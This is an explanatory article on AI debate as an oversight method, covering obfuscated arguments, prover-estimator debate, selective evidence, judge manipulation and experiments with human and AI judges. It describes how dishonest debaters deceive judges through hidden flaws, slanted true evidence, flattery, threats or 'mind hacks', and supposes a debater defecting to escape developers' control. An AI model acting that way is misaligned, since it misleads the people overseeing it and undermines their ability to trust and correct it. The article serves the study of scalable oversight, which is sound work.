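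Bob knows that F is false, so he knows there is a false claim somewhere. But at each of the twenty forks he has to guess which side it is on, and his chance of guessing right every time is about one in a million. If he guesses wrong even once, the debate ends at a true claim, the judge checks it, and Alice appears to have been right.

This is why failing to find a flaw provides almost no evidence that the argument is sound. If an argument of this size has one hidden flaw, about 99.9999% of debates will not reveal it. A judge who starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound should therefore be only about 50.00002% confident after a debate in which no flaw appears. In the prime-counting example from the 2018 proposal, by contrast, Bob always knew which half of the range contained the error, so his failure to find one would have been strong evidence that there was none.

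Checking claims at random helps only if there are many errors. In an argument with a million claims, a thousand random checks would find a single false claim about one time in a thousand. If the argument could fail only when a thousand of its claims were false, those checks would find at least one of them about 60% of the time.

A debate that follows one path can miss even a large number of errors. In another example by Barnes and colleagues, the debaters can count exactly only over small ranges and have to estimate over larger ones. Alice overstates a total and spreads the excess evenly over both halves of the range. Bob can't tell which half to challenge, and whichever he picks contains only about half of the excess. If she overstated the total by 1,000, about one remains after ten guesses. After several more, her count for the remaining range is probably correct.

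Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Alice says it has no factors below some number X and none above X. Bob knows one of these claims is false, but working out which would bring him closer to factoring the number, and RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to factor such numbers.

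The researchers don't expect this argument to fool a judge, because Bob might persuade the judge that a proof about a primality test is much easier to check than a search for factors. But in the physics debates, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying, and nothing set these arguments apart from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two examples already had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument worked out, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side.

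A judge who rejected every argument of this kind would reject many correct answers. Experts can be justifiably confident of an answer from long experience without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that the theoretical gains from debate mostly disappear when debaters have limited computing power. The set of problems on which a judge can trust the answer shrinks from NEXP to MA. These are roughly the problems where a debater could write out the whole proof for the judge to check quickly, so there is little need for a debate.

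### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

One way to avoid obfuscation is to accept this limit. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) describes protocols in which the honest side needs only a manageable (polynomial) number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. However, these protocols require a debater to write out a complete argument that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

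Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursion and give Bob an easier job. He doesn't have to find the flaw, only to say how likely each claim is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, and either of them may be dishonest. The debate runs like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob estimates the probability that her answer is right.
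2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. In the last round, the judge checks the current claim directly.

The game is zero-sum, and Alice can earn rewards at three stages. At the start she earns a small reward that increases, on average, with the probability Bob assigns to her answer. In each later round, the protocol compares Bob's estimate for the current claim with the estimate implied by his estimates for the subclaims. If they differ, Alice wins an amount proportional to the gap if she correctly predicted the direction of the gap, and loses that amount otherwise. In the last round, the judge's verdict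 replaces the subclaim estimates. The stakes grow by a fixed factor every round, so the judge's verdict counts most.

The reward depends on the size of Bob's error because a simple contest over who was right would encourage exaggeration. Barnes and Christiano had already noticed this problem in their own rules. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the judge favours whichever debater assigned the higher probability to the actual outcome, then a debater who says 99.99% beats an honest debater who says 98% in 98 cases out of 100.

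In one example of an obfuscated argument, Alice supports a wrong answer with ten subclaims. The argument requires all ten to be true, but one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob says that her answer is certainly wrong and that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be false. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. His estimates are consistent with each other, so Alice has no inconsistency to exploit.

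Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time out of ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Saying "too high" is no better. She doesn't get the starting reward either, because Bob gave her answer no chance of being right. Bob would have failed in earlier protocols because he couldn't locate the flaw, but here Alice has to locate an error and can't.

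Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is some Bob whose estimates she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth, and he needs only moderately more computing power than she does. They construct this Bob with a procedure nobody could run in practice, because every step requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but training would still have to find one. The bound on Bob's work also contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to break claims into very few subclaims.

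Bob also needs access to the same abilities as Alice. In the discussion of the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the guarantee wouldn't hold if Alice were a much stronger model than Bob or a very different one.

### What stability demands

The same protection also hurts an honest Alice. Suppose her answer is right and all ten subclaims are true, but Bob gives the same estimates as before. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only ten percentage points on each subclaim. When the judge confirms the one she picks, Alice gains only 0.1. If her case were a proof with a million necessary steps, Bob could spread his lie across all the steps and lose only a millionth.

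The stability assumption limits how thinly Bob can spread a lie across subclaims. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if its conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. This must hold however the errors in the subclaims are related. If ρ is small, Bob can't reject a true conclusion without being badly wrong about at least one subclaim.

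Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two thirds of studies have found effective. If there are 60 studies, ten of the 40 favorable ones would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. Bob's best way to deny the majority is to say that a random ten of the 40 are wrong. Each of the 40 then has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong while the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 40 necessary steps, a single error is enough, so Bob can deny the conclusion while giving each step only a 1 in 40 chance of being wrong, which makes ρ 40.

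The protocol can handle a larger ρ by raising the stakes faster from round to round, but this makes the reward for honesty very small. With d levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. For a proof of about a million necessary steps, split in half twenty times, ρ is 2 at each split and the guaranteed reward is about one two-millionth. Bob's estimates would have to be precise enough for training to detect a difference that small. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the protocol takes much less work than checking the full argument when ρ is far below the number of subclaims, but in a chain of necessary steps the two numbers are equal.

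The protocol therefore suits questions with many separate pieces of evidence, as in empirical science or law. It offers little for long mathematical proofs or other arguments that fail if a single step is wrong. Alice must also be able to correctly answer every subclaim the debate might reach, which excludes answers that a model gets right by intuition but can't break down into subclaims.

Alice can make some fragile arguments stable by replacing each basic fact with a majority vote over independent evidence for it, if there is enough of that evidence. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If ten studies all relied on the same faulty data set, the vote could be wrong, and a false answer would then win the debate.

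Apart from this case, a lack of stability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. A dishonest Alice still can't benefit, but an honest one may be unable to win. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that the protocol "will simply return no answer".

Barnes praised the technical work but argued in the same discussion that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments, and Irving agreed. The original difficulty was telling honest arguments that are long and fragile from obfuscated ones, and a judge could always have stayed safe by trusting neither. Barnes thinks the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 write-up, though the problem may turn out to be rarer than those examples suggest. The honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.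 *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which presents a newer protocol, likewise describes the prover-estimator result as limited to problems with sufficiently stable decompositions.

### Consistency along a single path

Prover-estimator debate checks consistency less widely than cross-examination does. The rewards depend only on how Bob's estimate for a claim compares with his estimates for its subclaims, and only along the path that Alice picks. If the same fact matters in two branches of the argument, Bob can call it likely in one and unlikely in the other without penalty. Neither debater can quote an old answer to show that the other has changed position.

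The protocol keeps one element of cross-examination. In the last round, Alice must give the relevant piece of her proof without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't adapt it to the dispute. The theory assumes that every subclaim has one correct answer, but in ordinary language Alice could write a subclaim with two meanings, and the protocol has no rule that makes her choose between them.

A debater could also exploit an inconsistent judge. Charlie Steiner described a judge who rates claims as more probable when they sound positive. Alice could word her subclaims so that the judge's answers contradict one another. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself. Irving called systematic human error a big issue and said fixing it may require protocols designed for particular kinds of error.

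### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play the prover-estimator game. The questions were about long passages from QuALITY, a reading comprehension benchmark. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. They updated the prover after every fifth batch, using reinforcement learning.

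Neither the prover nor the estimator learned its role. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no clear trend. The prover barely changed from its starting point, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. The larger models did no better, although training the largest took four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it could see the passage.

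Guan and Hou conclude that rules which reward honesty in theory don't necessarily produce honest behaviour in training, and that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. Their experiment can't establish the claim about scale, because the models were small, the debates were shallow and the judge's verdicts were noisy, all of which they list among the likely causes. They also trained the estimator to match the judge's verdicts, whereas the protocol would have rewarded it for whatever the prover lost. Kenton and colleagues found that a simpler debate between a solver and a critic reduced reward hacking on mathematics problems, so learning through debate can still help in some settings.

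The experiment also provides little evidence about obfuscation, because Guan and Hou didn't build arguments with hidden flaws or measure whether the prover produced any. Irving had complained in 2025 that most experiments since the OpenAI debates were too weak to detect obfuscation. Guan and Hou propose to test for it using deep arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, but only after they have a version of the game that the models can learn to play.

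## Selective evidence and how true statements mislead

Unlike an obfuscated argument, which contains a false step that nobody can find, selective evidence consists of statements that would each survive a check. Only the choice of statements misleads the judge. Economists study a similar problem in disclosure games, where a sender holds hard evidence and decides how much of it to show. Verifiable evidence stops the sender from lying, as Jiang (2019) points out in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, but it rarely rules out omission.

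Even honest debaters select their evidence, because no debate has room for all of it. Selection becomes a failure when it leaves the judge believing something false, and that error can't be detected from the debater's statements alone. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) describes a conversation about a charity in which a potential donor forms false beliefs because the other speaker omits important facts. This kind of deception can be detected by comparing the donor's beliefs with the facts, but not by counting false statements. The comparison requires someone who knows the facts, and debate is meant for questions where the judge doesn't know them.

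Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, define an extreme case of selective evidence, in which each piece is true on its own but together the pieces make a false explanation look more probable than the true one. In their tests on 14 families of language models, such evidence succeeded 74.4% of the time against proprietary models and 70.6% of the time against open ones. Models built for reasoning were easier to mislead, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a tendency to connect separate facts into a story. The tests included no opponent to supply the missing context, so we can infer little from them about how well the same evidence would work in a debate.

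### A judge who takes evidence at face value

The judge in feature debate updates its belief as if the revealed features were chosen at random. It never considers why a debater revealed one feature and withheld another.

This makes some questions unfair. Alice needs K disclosures to prove that K features are all 1, while Bob needs none, and the verdict gets worse with each disclosure she is short. Suppose ten coin-flip features are all 1, the question is whether they are, and each side has seven arguments. Alice can reveal only seven features, and each of the three she leaves hidden halves the judge's belief that all ten are 1, so the judge ends at 1/8. Bob wins by answering 1/8 and using his arguments to talk about other things.

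The judge can reach the wrong answer only when the correct answer is "yes". If one of the ten features were 0, Bob could reveal it in a single turn and the judge's belief would drop to 0, so Alice could never win with a false "yes".

A more suspicious judge would get the question right. Bob wants the judge's belief to be low, and a single 0 would have brought it all the way down. If he spends seven turns on irrelevant features instead, there is probably no 0 to reveal. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes this sceptical inference from silence as a major theme in disclosure research. It also cites support for the view that people are not sceptical enough. Its own model, like feature debate, goes further and uses a judge who does not account for selection at all.

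A debater's silence is informative only if the debater could have spoken. Alice also failed to reveal three of the ten features, but she had run out of turns, so a judge would be wrong to hold this against her. A judge who can't tell whether a debater has run out of turns or evidence can't safely conclude anything from the silence.

### Ten weak points against two strong ones

In an unfair question, a single missing fact can overturn the answer. Kovařík and Carey also analyse a more favourable kind of debate, in which each piece of evidence bears on the answer separately, like the pros and cons of buying a car. They require the pieces to be independent given the answer, meaning that if the judge already knew whether the car was a good buy, learning one fact about it wouldn't change how likely the others were.

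Evidence of this kind is easiest to follow in log-odds. The odds of "yes" are its probability divided by the probability of "no", and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and positive log-odds favour "yes". The strength of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence would be if the answer were "yes" than if it were "no". To update, the judge adds the strengths to its starting log-odds.

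Suppose the judge starts at 50% that the car is a good buy. Ten modest points favour buying it, each about 1.6 times as likely if the car is a good buy, so each adds 0.5 to the log-odds. Two serious points count against it, each about 4.5 times as likely if the car is a bad buy, so each subtracts 1.5. Everything the debaters know therefore gives log-odds of 10 × 0.5 − 2 × 1.5 = +2, so the correct probability that the car is a good buy is 88%.

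Alice argues for the car and Bob against it, and each uses the strongest evidence available. The judge's final belief depends on how many arguments each side has:

| Arguments per side | Shown for the car | Shown against it | Log-odds | Judge's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 27% |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | +1 | 73% |
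| 10 | 5 | 3 | +2 | 88% |

With two arguments a side, the winning answer is 12% and the debate error is 76 percentage points. Both debaters have made only true, relevant statements and had the same number of turns. Bob wins because he can make his case in two arguments, while Alice needs more. Adding rounds doesn't always improve the verdict, which is worse after two rounds than after one, and the judge reaches the right figure only after ten.

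Running the debate in both orders doesn't reveal this error, because the debaters draw on separate evidence and neither gains from speaking last. Kovařík and Carey show that perfect debaters have only one best answer in this case. When each side makes two arguments, the judge ends at 12% whichever debater goes first.

The table also assumes that Bob can fill his turns with irrelevant facts after he has used his two points. If he had no irrelevant facts and still had to speak, he would have to reveal points in the car's favour. Six arguments a side would then bring out all twelve facts, and the judge would reach 88% instead of 50%. The judge's ability to recognise irrelevant arguments and refuse to count them can therefore matter a great deal.

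### When the judge can stop early

Kovařík and Carey derive a rule for ending such a debate before its last round. If debaters present their strongest evidence first, each argument is at least as strong as any that the same debater makes afterwards. The judge can therefore multiply the strength of a debater's latest argument by the number of rounds left to find the furthest that the debater can still shift the judge's view. Once the losing side can no longer move the judge past the midpoint between the two answers, the winner is certain.

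Suppose Alice has answered 88% and Bob 12%, so the midpoint is 50%, or log-odds of 0. In a debate with four arguments a side, the judge's log-odds are −2 after two rounds. Alice's latest argument was worth 0.5, so her two remaining arguments can add at most 1. That is too little to reach the midpoint, so the judge can stop. With ten arguments a side, her eight remaining arguments could add up to 4, so the debate has to continue. It can end after seven rounds, when the judge's log-odds are +0.5 and Bob's latest argument was worth nothing.

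The rule only predicts who would win the full debate, so in the four-round version it saves half the time but gives the same wrong verdict.

The prediction also depends on the judge measuring the strength of each argument correctly and on the debaters leading with their best evidence. The basic game gives them no reason to lead with it, since the order doesn't change the final sum. The stopping rule gives them a reason, because a debater who saves its best point for the end may never get to use it.

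Independence is harder to guarantee. In the distracting-evidence example, the fix for a problem had no effect on the judge's belief until Bob raised the problem, and then it fully restored that belief. If an argument's strength can jump like that, the strength of earlier arguments doesn't limit how strong later ones can be.

A judge who knows how many relevant facts exist can also estimate how far off the verdict may be. Kovařík and Carey multiply the number of unseen facts by the strength of the stronger of the two final arguments. After two rounds about the car, eight facts remain and the stronger argument was worth 1.5, so the truth could be as much as 12 away from the verdict in log-odds, which rules out almost nothing. Treating the two sides separately gives a tighter bound. Unseen points for the car can be worth at most 0.5 each, so eight of them could raise the judge's log-odds from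 −2 to at most +2. The judge then knows that the probability could be as high as 88%, so 12% isn't a safe conclusion.

### Choosing which pixels to show

The 2018 image game tested selective evidence almost in isolation. Two programs argued over a handwritten digit by revealing pixels from it. Neither could lie about a pixel, so they could deceive only by choosing which pixels to reveal.

Irving and colleagues trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Much like the judge in feature debate, it therefore had no experience of evidence chosen to persuade it. The debaters needed no training. Before each move, a search program tried 10,000 continuations against the actual judge, so play was probably close to the best possible.

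When the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the judge compared only the two named digits. Otherwise it chose among all ten. In the version with a named digit, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any of them worked, averaging over three games per lie to reduce the effect of luck. Averaged over who moved first, debate did better than the judge alone under both rules:

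| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, false digit named in advance | Debate, no digit named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Two programs, one honest and one trying to mislead the judge, gave it much better evidence than random selection did. Much of the benefit depended on making the liar commit to a digit. If the liar has to defend an 8, the honest program can look for pixels that separate the true digit from an 8. Without that commitment, the liar can steer toward whichever wrong digit the revealed pixels begin to resemble. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten.

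Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, whereas the judge's mistakes on random pixels were more evenly spread. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only the white pixels that make up the digit, not the black background. An 8 contains most of the strokes of a 5 and adds another, so the honest program needed to show that the extra stroke was missing. A black pixel in the right place would have proved it, but the rules didn't allow debaters to reveal one. The restriction applied to both programs but favoured the liar, because only the honest program had to show that something was absent.

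### Quoting from a story the judge can't read

People arguing about a text have far more ways to choose their evidence. In the 2023 study in which debate beat consultancy by 84% to 74%, Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters that the judge couldn't see. They kept only difficult questions that seemed to need more than a sentence or two of context. Nineteen people took part, including twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations. The software marked quotations as genuine, so the judge knew the words were in the story but not what surrounded them. Debaters could still lie in the unquoted part of their arguments.

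After each round, the judge asked questions, gave a probability for each answer, and could continue for a small penalty. By the end of a debate, judges had seen 3.5% of the story on average. In consultancies, they had seen 5.8% but still did worse. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time.

One question received both treatments. The judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy comedy "The Cool War", sells weapons to two Cubans. The correct answer was that he wants scapegoats for his own plans. The wrong answer was that he wants the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, and a good quotation supports it. During the sale, Pashkov tells them, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

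In the debate, the dishonest side used this line. The honest side quoted a later passage in which Pashkov, who has taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car, and another in which the arrested Cubans complain that a Russian framed them. The judge noticed that this evidence came later in the story and that the dishonest side hadn't disputed it. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

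In the consultancy, a dishonest consultant quoted the same line several times and never mentioned that Pashkov had planted the invoice. When the judge asked what evidence someone on the other side would use, the consultant offered the Cubans' arrest and called it a tough sell. After eleven speeches, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence. The judge suspected that the consultant was hiding evidence but could not say what.

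Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of every wrong verdict in the sessions with human experts. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater hadn't presented important evidence when it was needed. Each condition had only about 25 failures, so a few cases would change these percentages noticeably. Still, the results suggest that a more skilled consultant would hide evidence better, while a more skilled honest debater would leave out less. But Michael and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too, and call for further tests of how the balance changes.

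Much of debate's advantage here may come from finding evidence rather than reasoning about it. Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage shrinks in experiments of this kind when the judge can see the passage. This is encouraging if the concern is omission, since the opponent's role is to bring out hidden evidence. But the results may not apply to questions where the judge already has the relevant facts and can't interpret them.

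A few short quotations were usually enough to settle these questions. Michael and colleagues warn that some knowledge, such as an expert's intuition, comes from many examples and can't be put so briefly. Like Alice with the car, a debater with that kind of knowledge has many small pieces of evidence for the right answer, but no short selection of them looks convincing.

### Bringing the missing evidence into the debate

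The opposing debater is the main protection against omission. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael was asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would also teach them to manipulate people. He replied that we have to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation. Irving and colleagues would strengthen the opponent's incentive to do so by telling judges to punish misleading conduct once an opponent has exposed it, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question.

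The opponent can expose selective evidence only if it knows what is missing. Using the same AI model on both sides, as Michael and colleagues suggest, would remove most differences in skill and access to information, but both copies can overlook the same fact.

The opponent also needs a chance to reply. Judges stopped after one round in 25% of the failed debates, and in another 8% they stopped right after changing their minds. In one single-round case, a judge read the two opening statements, decided nothing useful was likely to follow, and chose the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues recommend making judges wait at least one more round in both situations. This would have helped where the honest side had a reply ready, but it does little for Alice, who needs eight more rounds in the debate about the car.

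Letting debaters commit to general claims can save many of those rounds. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photograph, and each debater may reveal only one pixel of it. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each claim limits what the debater can say next, until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel and one of them reveals it.

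Debaters rarely have to reveal the pixel. If Alice states a colour and Bob knows it is wrong, he can win by revealing the pixel, so his silence implies that he agrees. This inference from silence is stronger than the earlier one because the judge knows that Bob could have revealed a pixel and had a reason to do so. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult when they played the game informally, but they ran no formal experiment.

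Commitments work less well when a case rests on many weak points. A debater can normally win by refuting just one of the opponent's arguments, so Bob could win by showing that one of Alice's ten points is unconvincing. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They add that people often struggle to judge such probabilistic arguments and that the idea needs testing.

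Larger quotation budgets, which seem a more direct solution, help only if the person choosing the quotations wants to supply the missing evidence. When Michael and colleagues tried different limits in pilot sessions, debaters struggled to build a coherent argument with shorter limits and didn't always use all of the longer ones. In the main study, consultants quoted more per round than debaters and over more rounds, yet their judges missed the key evidence more often. In the car example, the verdict gets worse when each side goes from one argument to two, and six arguments a side still get the judge only to 50%.

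A judge can also ask for what a consultant has left out. Participants in the 2023 study, who met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong, found that asking a consultant for evidence on the other side often didn't work, because a dishonest consultant could say there was none. It was more useful to ask for the text around a quotation, or for passages from parts of the story the consultant hadn't mentioned. Some judges described how the story would go if the other answer were correct and asked the consultant to disprove that version.

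This kind of questioning succeeded in a consultancy about "Muck Man", a story in which people have their bodies altered to live on other planets. The judge had to identify the main benefit of the alteration. The consultant argued for superhuman powers and quoted a fragment saying that the advantages of the altered bodies were greater on stranger worlds. The judge kept asking what came before and after the fragment, though at one point they were 75% convinced of the wrong answer. The consultant then supplied the missing text, which described a law that let convicts replace five years of their sentence with one year in an altered body. The judge chose the correct answer, efficient labour and shorter sentences.

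Michael and colleagues describe this outcome as unusual for a consultancy. The judge in "The Cool War" had also asked for more text, including the opening and the end of the story, but neither contained the planted invoice. Requests for context work best when the omitted evidence is close to something the judge has already seen, which is usually not the case in a large body of evidence.

The judge also can't assume that a debater who leaves something out is dishonest. Honest debaters left out important evidence in nearly half of the failed debates, so a judge who treated every omission as a trick would sometimes punish the side that was right.

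### A correct verdict from slanted evidence

All of these measures aim at the right verdict, but a judge may also learn other things from a debate. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) consider a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. Suppose the bridge is unsafe and a debater proves it. Many true facts could support the claim, and the debater can choose those that also suggest neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge then reaches the correct verdict on safety but also forms an impression of who is to blame, which nobody debated.

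An opponent is weak protection against a misleading impression that doesn't affect who wins, because it gains by changing the verdict and has little reason to spend a turn on anything else. In the model that Holland and colleagues analyse, even a slant too small to change the debate's outcome can add up over many rounds and reveal a good deal about the side question. They measure how much the debate record conveys about that question, but don't show that the judge ends up with a false belief.

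One proposed partial remedy lets a cross-examiner challenge a persistent lean across several rounds, even if no single statement is wrong enough to challenge. Examining more rounds together makes smaller leans detectable. The debaters do the same work in each round, but the judge has to check more. In the model, the judge can also sample the correct values and compare the debater's reports with them. But for evidence about a real bridge, someone would first have to decide what an unslanted selection looks like.

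## Manipulation of the judge

A debater manipulates the judge when it wins by exploiting a weakness in the judge, or in the software that runs the debate, instead of giving reasons that bear on the question. Manipulation can succeed even when the judge has every relevant fact, whereas a judge misled by selective evidence would usually get the answer right if given the missing facts.

One test for manipulation is whether a move would work just as well for the wrong answer. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reason this way in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. If repetition persuades a judge whether or not the claim is true, rewarding debaters for repetition can't make the judge more accurate.

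Manipulation is sometimes hard to separate from legitimate persuasion, because a single statement can be partly a reason and partly manipulation. Suppose Alice argues that a footbridge is unsafe by describing in vivid detail how another bridge of the same design collapsed with people on it. The collapse is relevant, so she is entitled to mention it. But if a dry report of it would have raised the judge's confidence that the footbridge is unsafe from 50% to 60%, and her account raises it to 80%, the other 20 points come from the storytelling.

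Flattery is a simpler case. If Alice says that only a careful judge will see the danger, she has given no evidence about the bridge, so any effect on the judge is manipulation. Whether a confident tone is evidence depends on the speaker. An engineer who sounds sure only when she is usually right gives the judge some evidence. But a debater rewarded for winning can learn to sound sure of either answer, and the judge then can't use its tone to tell which answer is right.

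A threat gives the judge a reason to vote for Alice, but not a reason to believe that the bridge is unsafe. Kovařík and Carey point out that a debater's bribes and threats can work even if it can't carry them out, as long as the judge believes it can. Cutting a debater off from money and the internet therefore isn't enough unless the judge knows about these limits and trusts them.

### Predictable errors and unforeseen ones

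Kovařík and Carey separate manipulation from the ordinary errors of an imperfect judge. They suggest modelling one such error by giving the judge in feature debate a wrong prior and leaving everything else unchanged. In the earlier debate about buying a car, all the evidence together took the judge from 50% to 88%. A judge who distrusts cars of that kind might start at 27%, which is 1 lower in log-odds. The same evidence would take this judge to 73%, 15 percentage points below the unbiased judge, and more evidence would shrink the gap.

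A wrong prior does more harm on other questions. In the debate where the judge kept changing sides, five features were all 1, and the judge gave each only a 1% chance of being 1. Such a world comes up once in ten billion times if the judge's prior is right, but once in 32 if each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Kovařík and Carey warn that the failures they construct for worst-case worlds might become normal with a biased judge.

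Debaters in the feature debate model cannot make threats, so calculations within the model put no limit on what a threat could do. Kovařík and Carey describe such tactics as "inconceivable in the corresponding simplified model". Researchers can add a weakness to the model once they know about it, but debaters in training may find it first.

### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable rather than whether it follows from the premises. It is worse than a wrong prior because it also distorts how the judge weighs new arguments.

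Irving and colleagues worry about a debate in which Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't, and Bob may not have room to establish them if the debate follows only one line of argument. If judges keep siding with Alice, training will teach both debaters to repeat the falsehood.

Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a majority vote among randomly chosen judges. Voting works if the judges make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. But if a common prejudice makes each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so voting amplifies the bias.

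Another countermeasure is to give better judges more weight. Developers could identify them by comparing their verdicts with majority votes or by testing them separately. Irving and colleagues cite psychological studies in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted belief bias, and one that linked resistance to this bias with skill at imagining alternative premises.

Developers could also train judges or change the conditions they work under. People score higher on science tests when asked what is known instead of what they believe. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, and one study found, surprisingly, that strong negative emotions reduced belief bias. If these measures aren't enough, knowing which questions people judge badly would still help developers avoid relying on debate for those questions.

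Irving and colleagues expect debaters to learn to influence the judge's belief bias too. If the judge has a prejudice that favours Alice, she gains from strengthening it and Bob gains from weakening it. The net effect depends on which is easier, and Irving and colleagues don't claim to know.

### An opponent who exposes the attempt

The most extreme manipulation Irving and colleagues consider is a "mind hack", in which a very capable AI uses text alone to talk a person into doing something dangerous. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to achieve this. If statements have to be short, a debater attempting a mind hack needs several, and its opponent can win by pointing out the attempt before it is complete.

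This safeguard works only if Bob notices the attempt, has a turn left, and faces a judge who is still willing to listen. To help Bob notice manipulation, Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the internal numbers a neural network computes while producing its output. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. It would not help a judge who believes a threat and is too frightened to vote against Alice.

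Irving and colleagues have their own doubt about relying on Bob. Debate could be safe because the debaters stay honest throughout training and never attempt manipulation, or because the debate corrects any attempt. Developers would like both protections, but if debaters never attempt manipulation, nobody finds out whether an opponent could stop them, and a sudden large defection might succeed.

They also describe how training could produce this situation. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out lies. Once neither lies, both forget how to point out lies, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Keeping older versions of the debaters as opponents sometimes prevents such cycles.

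Early attempts at manipulation might leave visible signs, such as a debater suddenly winning whenever it speaks first. Developers would get no such warning if the first successful attempt also freed the debater from their control.

### Whether persuasive debaters mislead judges

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training an AI to be as convincing as possible "sounds similar to training for deception". They hope that debaters will become better at exposing falsehoods as they become better at defending them. Three studies from 2024 tested this on models that newer systems surpassed long ago.

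Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, set AI debaters the same kind of task as Michael and colleagues had used, with verified quotations from science fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words in total. With GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant, the judges' accuracy was as follows:

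| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

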